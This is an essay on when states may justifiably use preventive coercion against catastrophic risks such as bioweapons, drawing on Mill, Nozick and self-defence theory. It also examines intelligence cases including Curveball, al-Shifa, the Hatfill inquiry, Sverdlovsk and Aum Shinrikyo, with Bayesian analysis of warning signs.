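# Coercive Prevention of Catastrophic Risks: When It Is Justified and How to Keep It from Expanding State Power

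## What preventive coercion is and what could justify it

Preventive coercion is state action that forces or forbids conduct to prevent future harm. Quarantine is an old example, and a ban on keeping explosives at home is another. The hardest cases involve catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that would kill very large numbers of people or cripple a society. If a government waits for such an event before acting, it will be too late to prevent the harm.

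In a hypothetical case, a small private company runs a biological laboratory on the edge of a city. A former employee tells the police that the owner is making a weapon that could start an epidemic. Some of the company's purchases are consistent with this claim, but they are also consistent with vaccine research. Nobody has fallen ill. The government could search the building, close it, seize its contents, detain the owner, or leave the company alone.

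A state that suspects a laboratory of making a weapon can go wrong in two ways. If it raids the laboratory and finds vaccine research, it has acted on a false alarm and has damaged a business, perhaps destroyed useful work, and locked up innocent people. If it holds off and the weapon is real, it has missed a threat, and millions may die. The second mistake looks much worse, but that doesn't justify always acting, because governments have also killed millions of people, and a state that may raid and detain on suspicion is itself a catastrophic risk.

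Writers define catastrophe differently. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. An epidemic that killed five million would fall far short of that, but any government would still call it a catastrophe, so the looser definition fits the laboratory case better.

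Force is pre-emptive when it is used against an attack that is about to happen, and preventive when it is used against a threat that may develop later. If the owner is loading a finished weapon into a van, officers who break down the door act pre-emptively. If the owner has only hired staff and ordered equipment, the same raid is preventive, and the officers know much less about what they are preventing. The informant may also be wrong about the owner's intentions. A threat is deliberate if someone intends mass harm, and inadvertent if someone may cause it by accident or neglect, as a badly run vaccine laboratory could.

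### Harm and the chance of harm

Punishment is fairly easy to explain in outline because the person has done something wrong, but the laboratory's owner has so far hurt no one. The usual starting point for deciding what a state may do to such a person is the harm principle, under which a state may restrict people's liberty against their will only to prevent harm to others. Its classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill applied the principle to dangers as well as injuries, holding that only "damage, or probability of damage" to others can justify interference. Even that is not always enough, since someone who wins a competitive examination hurts the losers but should not be stopped.

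Mill used the sale of poisons to test when prevention is justified. He held that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing a crime may step in before it happens. If people bought poison only to commit murder, a government would be right to ban its manufacture. But people also buy it for useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. Mill instead proposed a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would burden honest buyers little while leaving evidence that could identify a poisoner. The materials in the laboratory are dual-use too, and a register of purchases would be a sensible rule for them. However, a register works by making detection likely after the crime. That may deter a poisoner who fears execution, but it is much less effective against someone willing to be caught or die in order to cause an epidemic.

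Duff and Marshall (2015) distinguish two rules that are both called "the harm principle". The first permits coercion that would prevent harm, while the second permits coercion only against conduct that itself causes or risks harm. Suppose the owner has gone into hiding and would come out if officials detained his brother. The first rule allows the detention because it would prevent harm, but the second does not, because the brother's own conduct endangers nobody. Wilkinson (2007), in *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, gives a similar case in which officials quarantine a healthy person to draw out a contagious relative. Wilkinson sees a clear moral difference between acting against a threat and acting against someone with no causal part in it. Most people would agree, which is a reason to prefer the second rule.

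Even the second rule is very loose once risk counts, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, argues more generally that the principle fails to protect liberty if any negative effect on a person counts as harm, and that none of the narrower definitions of harm Holtug tries makes the principle plausible. Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk that comes to nothing harms the people exposed to it. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, reports that the dominant view is that it does not, but defends the unpopular view that exposure to unwanted risks can harm people. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, examines the related idea that imposing such a risk is wrong because the risk is itself harmful.

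The case against the laboratory does not depend on this dispute, because a government may act to prevent the epidemic without showing that the neighbours were already worse off before anything escaped. It does need some idea of how probable the damage must be before it may act, and Mill gives no guidance on that.

### Forbidding a risk and paying for the ban

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state on the basis of individual rights, takes up the question directly. How small a chance of violating someone's rights itself violates them? One natural answer is to multiply. Take the probability of the harm, *p*, and its size, *H*, and treat the act as a violation when their product reaches some fixed value:

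*p* × *H* ≥ *v*

The difficulty is in setting *v*. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so *v* can be no larger than a penny's worth of harm. If a death is valued at $10 million, purely for the arithmetic, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is an expected harm of one cent, which already reaches that limit. A rule that strict would forbid many ordinary activities. Nozick found it hard to imagine any principled way for the tradition to draw the line.

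That left him with three ways of treating a risky act. A state can forbid the act and punish it whether or not anyone gets hurt, allow it if the person pays those harmed, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed. Paying only those harmed is the easiest to administer and works tolerably for small risks. It fails for catastrophic ones, because no company could pay for a million deaths and the payment would not benefit the dead. Paying everyone exposed is no more practical when an epidemic could reach most of the world, so prohibition is the only option that makes sense for catastrophic risks.

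But a prohibition also burdens someone who might never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without an accident. Everyone else gains some safety, while the epileptic loses the use of a car in a society that depends on cars. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, those who gain the safety must compensate the epileptic for this disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They do not owe compensation to everyone they stop. A person who prevents someone from playing Russian roulette on them owes the player nothing. Neighbours who stop a factory owner from using a dangerous process also owe nothing, because losing one's most profitable option does not leave one worse off than in the normal situation. Nozick thought compensation might be due if the process were the owner's only way to earn a living.

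Nozick argues that the public's right to forbid an act can be conditional on compensating the person it stops. He is replying to the objection that the public either has a right to forbid the act and owes nothing, or has no such right and should not interfere. The condition also prevents some bans, because the public will not pay enough when the extra safety is worth less to it than the loss is to the person stopped.

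The principle is hard to apply because it depends on how an activity is described. Nozick admitted that the factory process can be described as just a more dangerous way of "earning a living", which is something everyone does, and the same is true of running a vaccine laboratory. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the book's justification of the state fails at every step. But one can accept a duty to compensate without accepting that justification, and the duty also has support from other sources.

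### Responsibility for a threat

Philosophers of self-defence explain the difference between the roulette player and the epileptic without asking how common driving is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) separates two justifications for harming someone. Under a lesser-evil justification, the person keeps the right not to be harmed, and others may override it only for the sake of something much more important. The person harmed is widely thought to be owed compensation. Under a liability justification, the person has no right against the harm in the circumstances. For example, an attacker hurt when an innocent victim fights back has no grounds for complaint and no claim to compensation.

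According to McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, a liable person must be morally responsible for threatening others with harm that they are not liable to suffer, and must have created the threat by doing something that the facts do not justify. The person need not be blameworthy. McMahan imagines a careful driver who maintains the car well but loses control through freak bad luck. The car will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up with the driver inside. The driver is not to blame, but chose to drive knowing that this carries a tiny risk to others. Since the two cannot share the harm, it is fair that the driver should bear it. By contrast, McMahan holds that a man is not liable if a villain has secretly rigged his phone so that making a call would set off a bomb and kill someone. The man is not responsible for the threat, because making a call is not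 a risky kind of activity and he had no way to foresee the result.

On this view, the state may make a person bear the burden of removing a threat, without wronging them, only if they are responsible for the threat. It may sometimes burden other people too, but only if it meets the stricter lesser-evil standard. Other philosophers define liability differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kimberly Ferzan limits it to blameworthy people, while Judith Jarvis Thomson extends it to anyone who will otherwise violate a right, including a helpless person whom the wind has blown down a well onto someone else.

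These theories are about individuals. Wilkinson applies them to governments by treating the state as a third party. If a gunman is about to shoot an innocent person, a bystander is permitted to stop the gunman, and a state does the same when it protects its citizens. The state might even have a stronger justification than the bystander, because it can give the accused due process.

### Three people who endanger others

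Suppose first that the laboratory's owner really is building a weapon. Ferzan, McMahan and Thomson would all count the owner liable once the attack had begun. The owner's liability is less clear months earlier, because the owner does not yet threaten anyone as a gunman does. McMahan asks whether a person can be liable for intending to kill an innocent person in the future, and whether active preparation makes a difference. He calls these questions crucial to preventive defence and leaves them open. Mill's answer, that evident preparation is enough, seems right for a weapon of this kind, because there may be no later chance to stop it.

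The owner may therefore have to bear the loss of the laboratory, arrest and, if nothing gentler would work, lethal force, all without compensation. Even against a guilty person, force must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman about to slap someone over spilled tomato juice. The victim may not kill her with a flamethrower, even if there is no other way to avoid the slap. This limit will seldom matter when mass death is at stake, though needless force remains wrong. Theorists disagree about an owner who only pretends to have a weapon, say for extortion. Some hold the bluffer liable. David Clark thinks the bluffer is not liable but still forfeits the right to complain or seek compensation. On either view, the state owes the bluffer nothing for having believed the bluff.

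Now suppose that the owner is a scientist who honestly but mistakenly believes that the laboratory is safe. A scientist who skipped the checks is negligent and deserves some blame, but one who made every check and relied on mistaken guidance may deserve none. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible" for threateners like the second scientist, who have good grounds for thinking that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm but are mistaken. Unlike the man with the rigged phone, both scientists chose to work with dangerous germs, knowing that this kind of work is risky. On McMahan's account, that is enough to make them liable if the work threatens others.

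Good faith removes some or all of the scientist's blame, but the state still has grounds to stop the work because the scientist has chosen to put other people in danger. An epidemic that starts with a leak can kill as many people as a planned one. Good faith does limit how much of the burden the state may place on the scientist. McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree. If the pedestrian could save herself by injuring the driver and accepting a moderate injury of her own, she might have to do that instead of killing him, because he is not to blame. By the same reasoning, the public should bear some of the cost of making the laboratory safe. It could pay for better equipment or keep the staff on salary while the building is shut. It would not owe a weapon-maker this help.

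This is consistent with the rule that a liable person has no claim to compensation, because people are liable only to a certain amount of harm. Several writers, including McMahan, allow what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls combined justifications, in which liability justifies part of the harm and the rest must be justified as the lesser evil. The person can claim compensation for that second part. A scientist is liable to lose the dangerous experiment, much as Nozick's factory owner loses the dangerous process. Closing the whole institute for a year as a precaution, or ending the scientist's career, plausibly exceeds that liability.

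The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews critics of this approach. Seth Lazar objects that choosing a foreseeably risky activity and then having bizarre bad luck is too weak a basis for losing one's right to life. This objection is much weaker when the person would lose a laboratory rather than their life. Jonathan Quong argues that the careful driver keeps the right to life because careful driving, as a practice, is worth its risks. That argument cannot settle the scientist's case, because the dispute is usually about whether research that could start an epidemic is worth its risks. Quong also denies that blame affects how much defensive harm is proportionate, because he thinks it would be strange if one could do more to stop an ordinary mugger than to stop a mugger acting under mild coercion. If he is right about this, the scientist's better claim to compensation cannot rest on blamelessness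 alone and would need something like Nozick's principle to support it.

The third person has a dangerous infection and caught it on the bus. *Reciprocity and Ethical Tuberculosis Treatment and Control* notes that tuberculosis is a disease of poverty and that people can hardly be blamed for catching it when they go to work or take public transport. Such a person resembles the one falling down the well. Thomson would permit defensive force against them, but McMahan would not, at least not on grounds of liability. Wilkinson largely avoids this disagreement by focusing on what infected people do rather than how they caught the disease. Once health officials have credibly told someone that they are contagious and how to avoid infecting others, that person becomes responsible for the threat if they refuse to take those steps. The same goes for a scientist who carries on after a clear warning. Most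 people do not refuse. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, roughly 30,000 people in the Toronto area went into quarantine, and the city's health department reported writing only 22 orders for mandatory detention.

Quarantine also confines people who were never infected. Some residents of a sealed apartment block, for example, are healthy and threaten nobody. Wilkinson classes them as innocent bystanders, so self-defence cannot justify confining them, and the government must show that confinement is much the lesser evil. Confining them for a few weeks to prevent thousands of deaths could meet that standard. But they keep their rights throughout, and their claim to compensation is as strong as anyone's. *COVID-19 and the ethics of quarantine* takes four principles for quarantine from Ross Upshur, including reciprocity, a society's readiness to compensate those it confines.

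Governments have been inconsistent about compensation. After SARS, Ontario paid people who had lost wages up to 500 Canadian dollars a day and 6,000 in total. During COVID-19, Australia charged returning travellers for their own hotel quarantine, and many participants in the study *Reciprocity, Fairness and the Financial Burden of Undertaking COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine* did not think this was fair. Holm (2020), in *A general approach to compensation for losses incurred*, surveys existing schemes and finds them clearly insufficient.

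People accept quarantine much more readily than preventive detention, which keeps offenders locked up beyond any deserved punishment because officials expect them to reoffend. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Douglas (2019) doubts that the moral difference is as large as it seems. Both practices confine people who do not deserve it in order to reduce a risk to the public. Douglas rejects six arguments that detention is always worse in at least one respect. Some of them do not hold in every case. For example, detention does not always do less good, since holding an unreformed terrorist may protect more people than quarantining someone who is very unlikely to be infected. Detention may still be worse in most cases, a question Douglas leaves to empirical research.

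If the alarm was false and the owner was making vaccines all along, he is responsible for no threat and has as good a claim as the healthy resident of the sealed block. McMahan describes a stranded motorist whose twin is an escaped murderer. A frightened householder mistakes him for the twin and attacks. The mistake is reasonable, but the motorist has lost none of his rights, and the householder is responsible for an unjust threat. A government that raids an innocent laboratory on good evidence is in the householder's position. The officials may deserve no blame, but they took the risk on the public's behalf, so the public should compensate the owner in full.

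### The state as a source of catastrophe

All of this assumes that officials identify threats honestly and competently. Mill warned that the government's power to prevent crimes is far more open to abuse than its power to punish them, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some offence easier. Wilkinson recounts how the self-defence argument has been misused. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination partly on the principle that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. In 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Holmes cited that ruling to support the forced sterilisation of a woman whom the authorities had deemed an imbecile. The Nazis took similar reasoning about defending society against bad heredity to its extreme in their crimes.

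Wilkinson replies that self-defence, properly understood, supports none of this. There was no good reason to think the victims would cause harm, the science was inept, and the supposed beneficiary was "society" or the race rather than any individual in danger. This reply succeeds as a defence of the argument, but it is less reassuring about institutions, since the court in 1927 presumably believed it was applying a sound principle to a real danger.

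The harshest measures can also look reasonable when the danger is large enough. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even in the optimistic version, governments pay informants, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom thinks that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if preventing the destruction of whole regions truly required it. But officials seldom know that a measure is truly necessary. Politicians also tend to reach for more power in a crisis, as the researcher Luke Kemp argues in an article that CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) introduces.

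A fair comparison therefore has to include the expected harm if officials later use a power for purposes other than the one that justified it. Suppose that a power to raid laboratories on suspicion reduces the yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill ten million people by one in ten thousand. In expectation, it saves a thousand lives a year. If it also raises the yearly chance of a government that kills ten million people by one in ten thousand, the expected deaths cancel the expected lives saved. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the second probability well, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to treating it as zero.

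## Finding out whether the threat is real

Before officials can decide what to do about the laboratory, they have to work out what its staff are doing. A weapons project that has not yet hurt anyone leaves only traces, and vaccine research leaves many of the same ones. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, dealt with this problem after the invasion of Iraq. It noted that the technology for producing chemical and biological agents seldom differs from what ordinary industry uses. The same knowledge can also serve either purpose, since a scientist who understands how a germ spreads may want to stop it or help it spread.

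The committee also distinguished a capability from a programme. A country has a capability if it has the knowledge, facilities and raw materials to make a weapon. It has a programme if it has assigned people, resources and managers to developing or producing one. By this standard any competent vaccine company comes close to having a capability, so finding a capability in the laboratory would be little evidence of a programme. The police need to know what the owner intends, and a guilty owner has good reason to hide it. Even his staff may not know, because few people in a weapons programme see more than their own part of the work.

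Real cases are also rare. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and release airborne biological weapons: those of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. After Aum's attacks, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, but this did not happen. This rarity makes detection harder, because nearly all the laboratories that look suspicious will be innocent.

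### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose that tips and odd purchases lead officials to flag 100,000 laboratories over many years, and that one in every 1,000 is a weapons project, leaving 100 weapons projects and 99,900 innocent laboratories. Officials then look for a warning sign, such as rooms that a company leaves out of its safety records. The sign appears in 90% of weapons projects. It also appears in 2% of innocent laboratories, perhaps because some companies hide a valuable process from competitors.

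This sounds like a good test, and many people would guess that a laboratory with hidden rooms is probably making a weapon. But the sign appears in 90 weapons projects and 1,998 innocent laboratories. Of the 2,088 laboratories that show it, only 90 are dangerous, or about 4.3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

*P*(weapon | sign) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

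People can easily confuse the 90% chance that a weapons project has hidden rooms with the chance that a laboratory with hidden rooms is a weapons project.

Hidden rooms are still useful evidence, because finding them makes a weapons project about 43 times more probable. They are 45 times as common in weapons projects as in innocent laboratories (90% against 2%), so finding them multiplies the odds by 45, from 1:999 to 45:999. A second sign of the same strength, such as orders placed under a false company name, would multiply the odds by 45 again, to 2,025:999, or a probability of about 67%.

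That second step works only if the signs are independent, meaning that an innocent laboratory with hidden rooms is no more likely than any other innocent laboratory to use a false name, and the same holds among weapons projects. Suppose instead that the second piece of evidence is a neighbour's report of hidden rooms, which the neighbour heard about from the former employee. The neighbour would repeat the story whether or not the owner was making a weapon, so the report multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 4.3%, even if ten more neighbours repeat the same story.

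Signs can also share an innocent cause. A company that fears industrial spies might hide rooms and also order supplies under a false name. If half of the innocent companies with hidden rooms also use false names, the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the probability rises to about 7.5%. This kind of dependence is harder to spot than a repeated rumour, because both observations are true and come from different people.

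The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows for real laboratories. If one flagged laboratory in 100 were a weapons project, a laboratory with a single sign would have about a 31% chance of being one. If the figure were one in 10,000, the chance would be less than half of one per cent. Officials can at least say which figure they assumed. They should also take into account the signs they looked for and didn't find. If the starting figure is one in 1,000, finding no hidden rooms lowers the chance to about one in 10,000.

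### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and said it had mobile factories for making them. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council the following February. According to the National Security Archive, the Silberman-Robb commission and a Senate committee both traced Powell's claim to the CIA, which had relied mainly on second-hand information from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball. After the invasion, investigators found no mobile factories and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s.

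The agencies did have grounds for suspicion. Iraq had made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and concealed this for years before admitting it in 1995. Western agencies had underestimated that programme, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors observes that remembering such a failure can lead analysts to overestimate the next threat. But Iraq's past showed only that it might have started making the weapons again, and the agencies depended on Curveball for the claim that it had.

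He provided almost 100 reports, all through a foreign intelligence service that would not let the Americans question him. The US defence office that passed them on did not check whether he was reliable, because it thought its job was only to relay them. Three other people seemed to confirm his story, with one report each. One of them later retracted his. Intelligence officers had judged another to be a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate. Like the repeating neighbours in the laboratory case, the hundred reports all depended on one source, so they were worthless if he was lying.

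Analysts also explained away contrary evidence. Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks would have used. Analysts guessed that it was a temporary wall the Iraqis had put up to fool the satellites. When searches for the trucks failed, a CIA memorandum took this as a sign that the Iraqis had hidden them well. A search can't test a claim if analysts treat both finding the trucks and failing to find them as support for it. In the case of chemical weapons, analysts thought they saw more activity at Iraqi depots. Much of the apparent increase may have arisen because satellites had started photographing the depots more often, which the analysts didn't realise.

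Checks eventually showed that Curveball's story was false. He said he was at a fatal accident at a weapons plant in 1998, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. His employer had also dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports. It suspected he had lied to gain asylum. Investigators could have made some of these checks before the war, and Powell could at least have learned how much depended on one man.

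The Silberman-Robb commission, which the US president had set up, concluded that having no human sources is better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies". The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported the commission's finding that Curveball influenced assessments even on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. Some analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical weapons programme, but changed their minds because they believed him about the biological one.

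Britain made similar mistakes. After the war, British intelligence had to withdraw key claims, including one that Iraq had recently produced biological agents, according to the Acronym Institute's summary of the Butler findings. Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians, but RFE/RL reported his finding that a key government dossier had left out vital warnings about the limits of the intelligence. The public therefore saw a stronger case than the analysts had made.

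### A factory in Khartoum and a scientist in Washington

In August 1998 terrorists bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The United States responded with cruise missiles, some of which destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes how little evidence American officials released. They said that a soil sample from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve gas VX. The sample was supposedly collected two months before the attack, and a laboratory analysed it a month later.

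Even if the analysis was right, officials had to infer that the chemical came from the factory and that nobody would have it for an innocent reason. They claimed that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, which would reduce the 2% in the laboratory calculation to almost zero. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a fierce critic of the strike, cited a *New York Times* report that the agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty had contradicted this claim. If the agency was right, the sample was weaker evidence than officials had said. The State Department's intelligence bureau had also expressed strong doubts about the evidence.

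Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed, at most, that the chemical had been present months before the attack. It called for a site inspection and asked the United States to release its evidence and compensate the civilian victims. A chemist named Tullius later described samples from 13 places at the factory, including a septic tank that had collected chemicals from the whole site. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), several laboratories found no trace of EMPTA or its breakdown product in any of them. Tests done after the attack could not show everything that had once been there, but these results count strongly against regular production.

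According to an article in The New York Review of Books, later testimony by an al-Qaeda defector, Jamal al-Fadl, partly supports the American claim that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But al-Qaeda could have been working in the city without using this factory. Before the strike, the United States could have had another laboratory analyse a second soil sample at little expense. The owners sued afterwards, but no court examined the evidence. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America* records that the federal court treated the dispute as a political question unsuitable for judges.

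In Steven Hatfill's case the threat was real, but investigators suspected the wrong man. In late 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people and making 17 ill. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly named Hatfill, a former army scientist, as a "person of interest" (ABC News, *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million*). Prosecutors never charged him. Willman (2008), in *Leaks, Focus on Single Suspect Undercut Anthrax Probe*, found that investigators themselves blamed leaks and fixating on one suspect too early for damaging the inquiry.

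The problem of rare cases remains even when investigators know that a crime has happened. Suppose 1,000 people had the skill and access to send the letters, and only one of them did. A suspicious detail that fits 2% of the innocent people fits about 20 of them. Someone it fits has roughly a 4.3% chance of being guilty, the same as in the example of the laboratory with hidden rooms. Investigators who study only that person will keep finding details that seem to fit, without learning how many other people they fit too. To correct this error, they need to investigate the other candidates just as closely.

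In 2008 the government settled Hatfill's lawsuit over the leaks for $2.825 million and an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting wrongdoing (Department of Justice, *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs*, 2008). The department later concluded that another government scientist, Bruce Ivins, had acted alone (announcement in emptywheel, *DOJ Anthrax Report Working Thread*, 2010). Ivins had died by then, so no jury tested that conclusion either.

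### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

Officials who demand proof before believing anything will avoid many false alarms, but they can miss very large threats. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes as unparalleled in scope. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people.

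The first reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from Soviet émigrés, and some put the deaths in the thousands. The CIA initially thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons accident. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. By March 1980 a US interagency group had considered and rejected innocent explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* gives the group's conclusion that there was a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident provided evidence of weapons stocks,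 but dissented in part because it thought the evidence inadequate to show that the site was currently producing weapons.

Soviet officials said people in Sverdlovsk had caught anthrax from tainted meat. This explanation seemed reasonable because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical of the American account. Most of it was second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. US officials had also accused Soviet allies of attacking troops in Southeast Asia with a toxin known as "yellow rain", and investigators including Meselson later found that accusation unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what was then known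 about anthrax.

Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, saw from the timing and pattern of the cases that the anthrax had spread through the air in a single event. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, he and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat, while KGB agents took medical records from his office.

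The question remained open until outsiders could visit. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that a weapons facility had caused it. Meselson led research trips to the city in 1992 and 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Autopsies were also consistent with an airborne release. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* covers most of the deaths and reports damage characteristic of inhaled anthrax in all 42 cases. Meselson had changed his mind, and he had much better evidence than either side had in 1980.

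The American analysts had been right about the leak but wrong about some of the details. People had gone on dying for nearly two months, and the analysts thought inhaled anthrax killed too quickly to explain that. They supposed that the later victims had eaten contaminated meat. Meselson had reasonably objected that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax. It later turned out that people who inhale the spores can take weeks to fall ill, so inhalation could explain the later deaths too.

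They had also underestimated the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director, defected and revealed how large it was. After the accident, Moscow had set up a new facility in Kazakhstan, which an American team first saw in 1995. The leak was an accident, caused by maintenance workers failing to replace a filter. A visit by independent doctors in 1979 could have revealed both the leak and the deliberate programme behind it.

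The convention gave nobody the right to make that visit, and it still doesn't. It has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a meeting of member states that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, and warned that artificial intelligence is making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A government that suspects a violation today therefore has much the same problem as the American analysts had in 1980.

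### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and attacked several places that year with a biological toxin. Nobody noticed the attacks because the toxin was harmless. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Pets and birds died, and residents complained of a foul smell and a strange residue, but no one was hurt.

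Before 1995, the authorities could have known about the smell, the residue and the dead animals. These were weak evidence of a weapons programme, because most complaints about smells have harmless causes. Police who raided a site on such evidence alone would usually find no weapons. But investigators could have had the residue tested in a laboratory without much intrusion on anyone's liberty, and a positive result would have been much stronger evidence than further complaints.

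Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the group, which succeeded with chemical weapons after its biological ones had failed. If the police find that the laboratory's owner has tried to make a weapon and produced something harmless, they should be more worried than before. He lacks skill, but they now have evidence of his intention, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

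### Checks before acting

Intelligence officers should begin by tracing each report back to the person who first made it. The Committee of Privy Counsellors suggests asking whether the informant could really have seen what he describes, whether he understands it, whether he is after money or approval, and whether someone has fed him the story. In the laboratory case, the police should find out whether the former employee ever worked in the hidden rooms, and whether he left after a quarrel. Even an honest second source may add little. In the committee's example, an agent reports that a factory has started up, and a photograph shows trucks moving around it. If the agent based his report only on seeing the trucks, both sources rest on the same observation.

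Tracing also makes errors easier to fix. When officers decide that an informant has lied, they need to find and correct every document that relies on him. The Americans issued a warning about one fabricator in 2002 but did not attach it to his original report, so analysts had to remember the warning. A single source can still deserve attention. As the committee points out, one photograph of missiles on their launchers outweighs any number of agents who say there are none.

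Officials also need to say how sure they are, and why. The American estimate of 2002 described Curveball as "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought he was trustworthy. The British committee heard that some readers saw important differences between "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows", although the drafters had no agreed definitions. A rough number, such as "about 4%, assuming that one flagged laboratory in 1,000 is a weapons project", is less open to misreading and easier to challenge.

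Agreement on a conclusion can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In 2002 the CIA and the US Department of Energy both thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA's conclusion depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were for something else but found the remaining evidence sufficient. Each agency therefore rejected a premise the other needed, but readers learned only that most agencies agreed.

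Someone should also have the job of arguing that the suspect is innocent. The British committee saw a case for using a "devil's advocate" in this way to counter the pressure towards a shared opinion. For the laboratory, the advocate might argue that the owner is hiding a valuable vaccine process and that the former employee wants revenge. The police could then look for evidence, such as research records or a dispute over wages, that would help show whether this story or the one about a weapon is true. The advocate has to start early, because people who have already made up their minds can easily explain away new evidence.

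This job can be risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that two CIA analysts lost their posts for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. The advocate may also be wrong, as Meselson was for years about Sverdlovsk. But he had identified weaknesses in the American case and supported the thorough investigation that settled the question. If an organisation punishes people for raising doubts, they will raise fewer, including correct ones.

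Independent inspection can do more than any of these checks on paper. The British committee judged that the UN inspectors in Iraq between 1991 and 1998 had in many ways achieved more than national intelligence agencies could. In 1995 they confronted Iraq with evidence of imports far beyond its civilian needs, which helped force it to admit its old biological programme. Saddam Hussein, fearing the inspectors, had already ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991. But he did this in secret and later could not account for everything, so suspicion remained.

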